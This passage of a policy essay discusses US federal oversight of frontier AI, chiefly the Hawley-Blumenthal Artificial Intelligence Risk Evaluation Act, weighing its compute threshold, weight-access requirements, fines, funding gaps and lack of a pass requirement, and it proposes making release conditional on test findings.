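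A compulsory review needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

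Suppose the center can evaluate ten models a year and developers submit 25. With a deadline, the public is exposed to 15 models a year whose evaluations aren't finished, while without one, developers wait in a queue that grows by 15 models a year, which is what Sacks fears. Charging developers for the evaluations would let the understaffed center grow with its workload, and would cost them far less than waiting.

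Congressional interest grew in November. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. More than two dozen House members joined a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and help Congress respond.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

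The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the most developed example of a rule that binds few companies and demands a lot of them, predates all of these events. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but has no revenue test.

The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program, and every covered developer would have to take part. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release a covered model, including as open source, without complying. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, based on the test results. The program would end after seven years unless Congress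 renewed it.

One argument for this combination is that federal testers, rather than the developers, would supply the evidence Amodei was waiting for in January. A disclosure law gives the government only summaries of tests that companies chose and ran. Under this b, federal testers with access to the weights could look for what a company had missed or left out. Ordinary businesses would have no new duties unless they built, owned or substantially modified a covered model. The program would also expire, so Congress would not need to repeal it if the models proved harmless.

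The heavy duties also make the threshold more important. A developer has good reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations if crossing 10^26 means giving the government the weights and risking a delay. Hardly any developer would redesign a model just to avoid publishing a report. Better methods make it easier to stay below the threshold, and a model like GPT-5 may have been below it anyway. Biometric Update expected the compute trigger to be disputed for this reason. The Secretary of Energy could propose a broader or narrower definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

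The threshold may also cover companies not usually thought of as frontier developers. The bill applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model for commercial use, but does not define the phrase. A startup that adapted a large open model could have to join the program, even if it spent only a few thousand dollars on its own computing.

Other objections concern the government's role. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding and calls it a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly become active regulation. That may be true, but the sponsors were open about it, since they told the department to recommend licensing and oversight rules. The lack of money is more serious, because the department would need scarce experts within three months. It would also collect the weights of several companies' best models, so a single theft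 from the government could be worse than a theft from any one developer.

Biometric Update writes that the fines are high enough to hurt even the largest companies. At the minimum rate, they come to $365 million a year, less than 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose more, but a rich company might accept the minimum fine in order to release early.

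The bill's biggest weakness is that it requires developers to take part in testing but doesn't require their models to pass. If testers found that a model could plan a major attack on a power grid, the department would give the developer a formal report and suggest ways to contain the danger. The developer could then release the model, as long as it had cooperated. The ban also applies only to providing access outside the company, so it would not have stopped the July break-ins. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, says testing before release is "not enough" without reports of what goes wrong afterwards.

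Congress could fix much of this by turning the bill into an if-then commitment. The testing could stay as it is, but a short list of findings about a model's abilities would block its release until the developer had dealt with them. Developers could appeal to a court. Those whose models produced none of these findings would only have to cooperate with the testing. Containment during testing would need a separate duty, because the developer has already been running the model by the time it reaches federal testers.

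The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the latest action as the bill's referral to committee, on the day it was introduced. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
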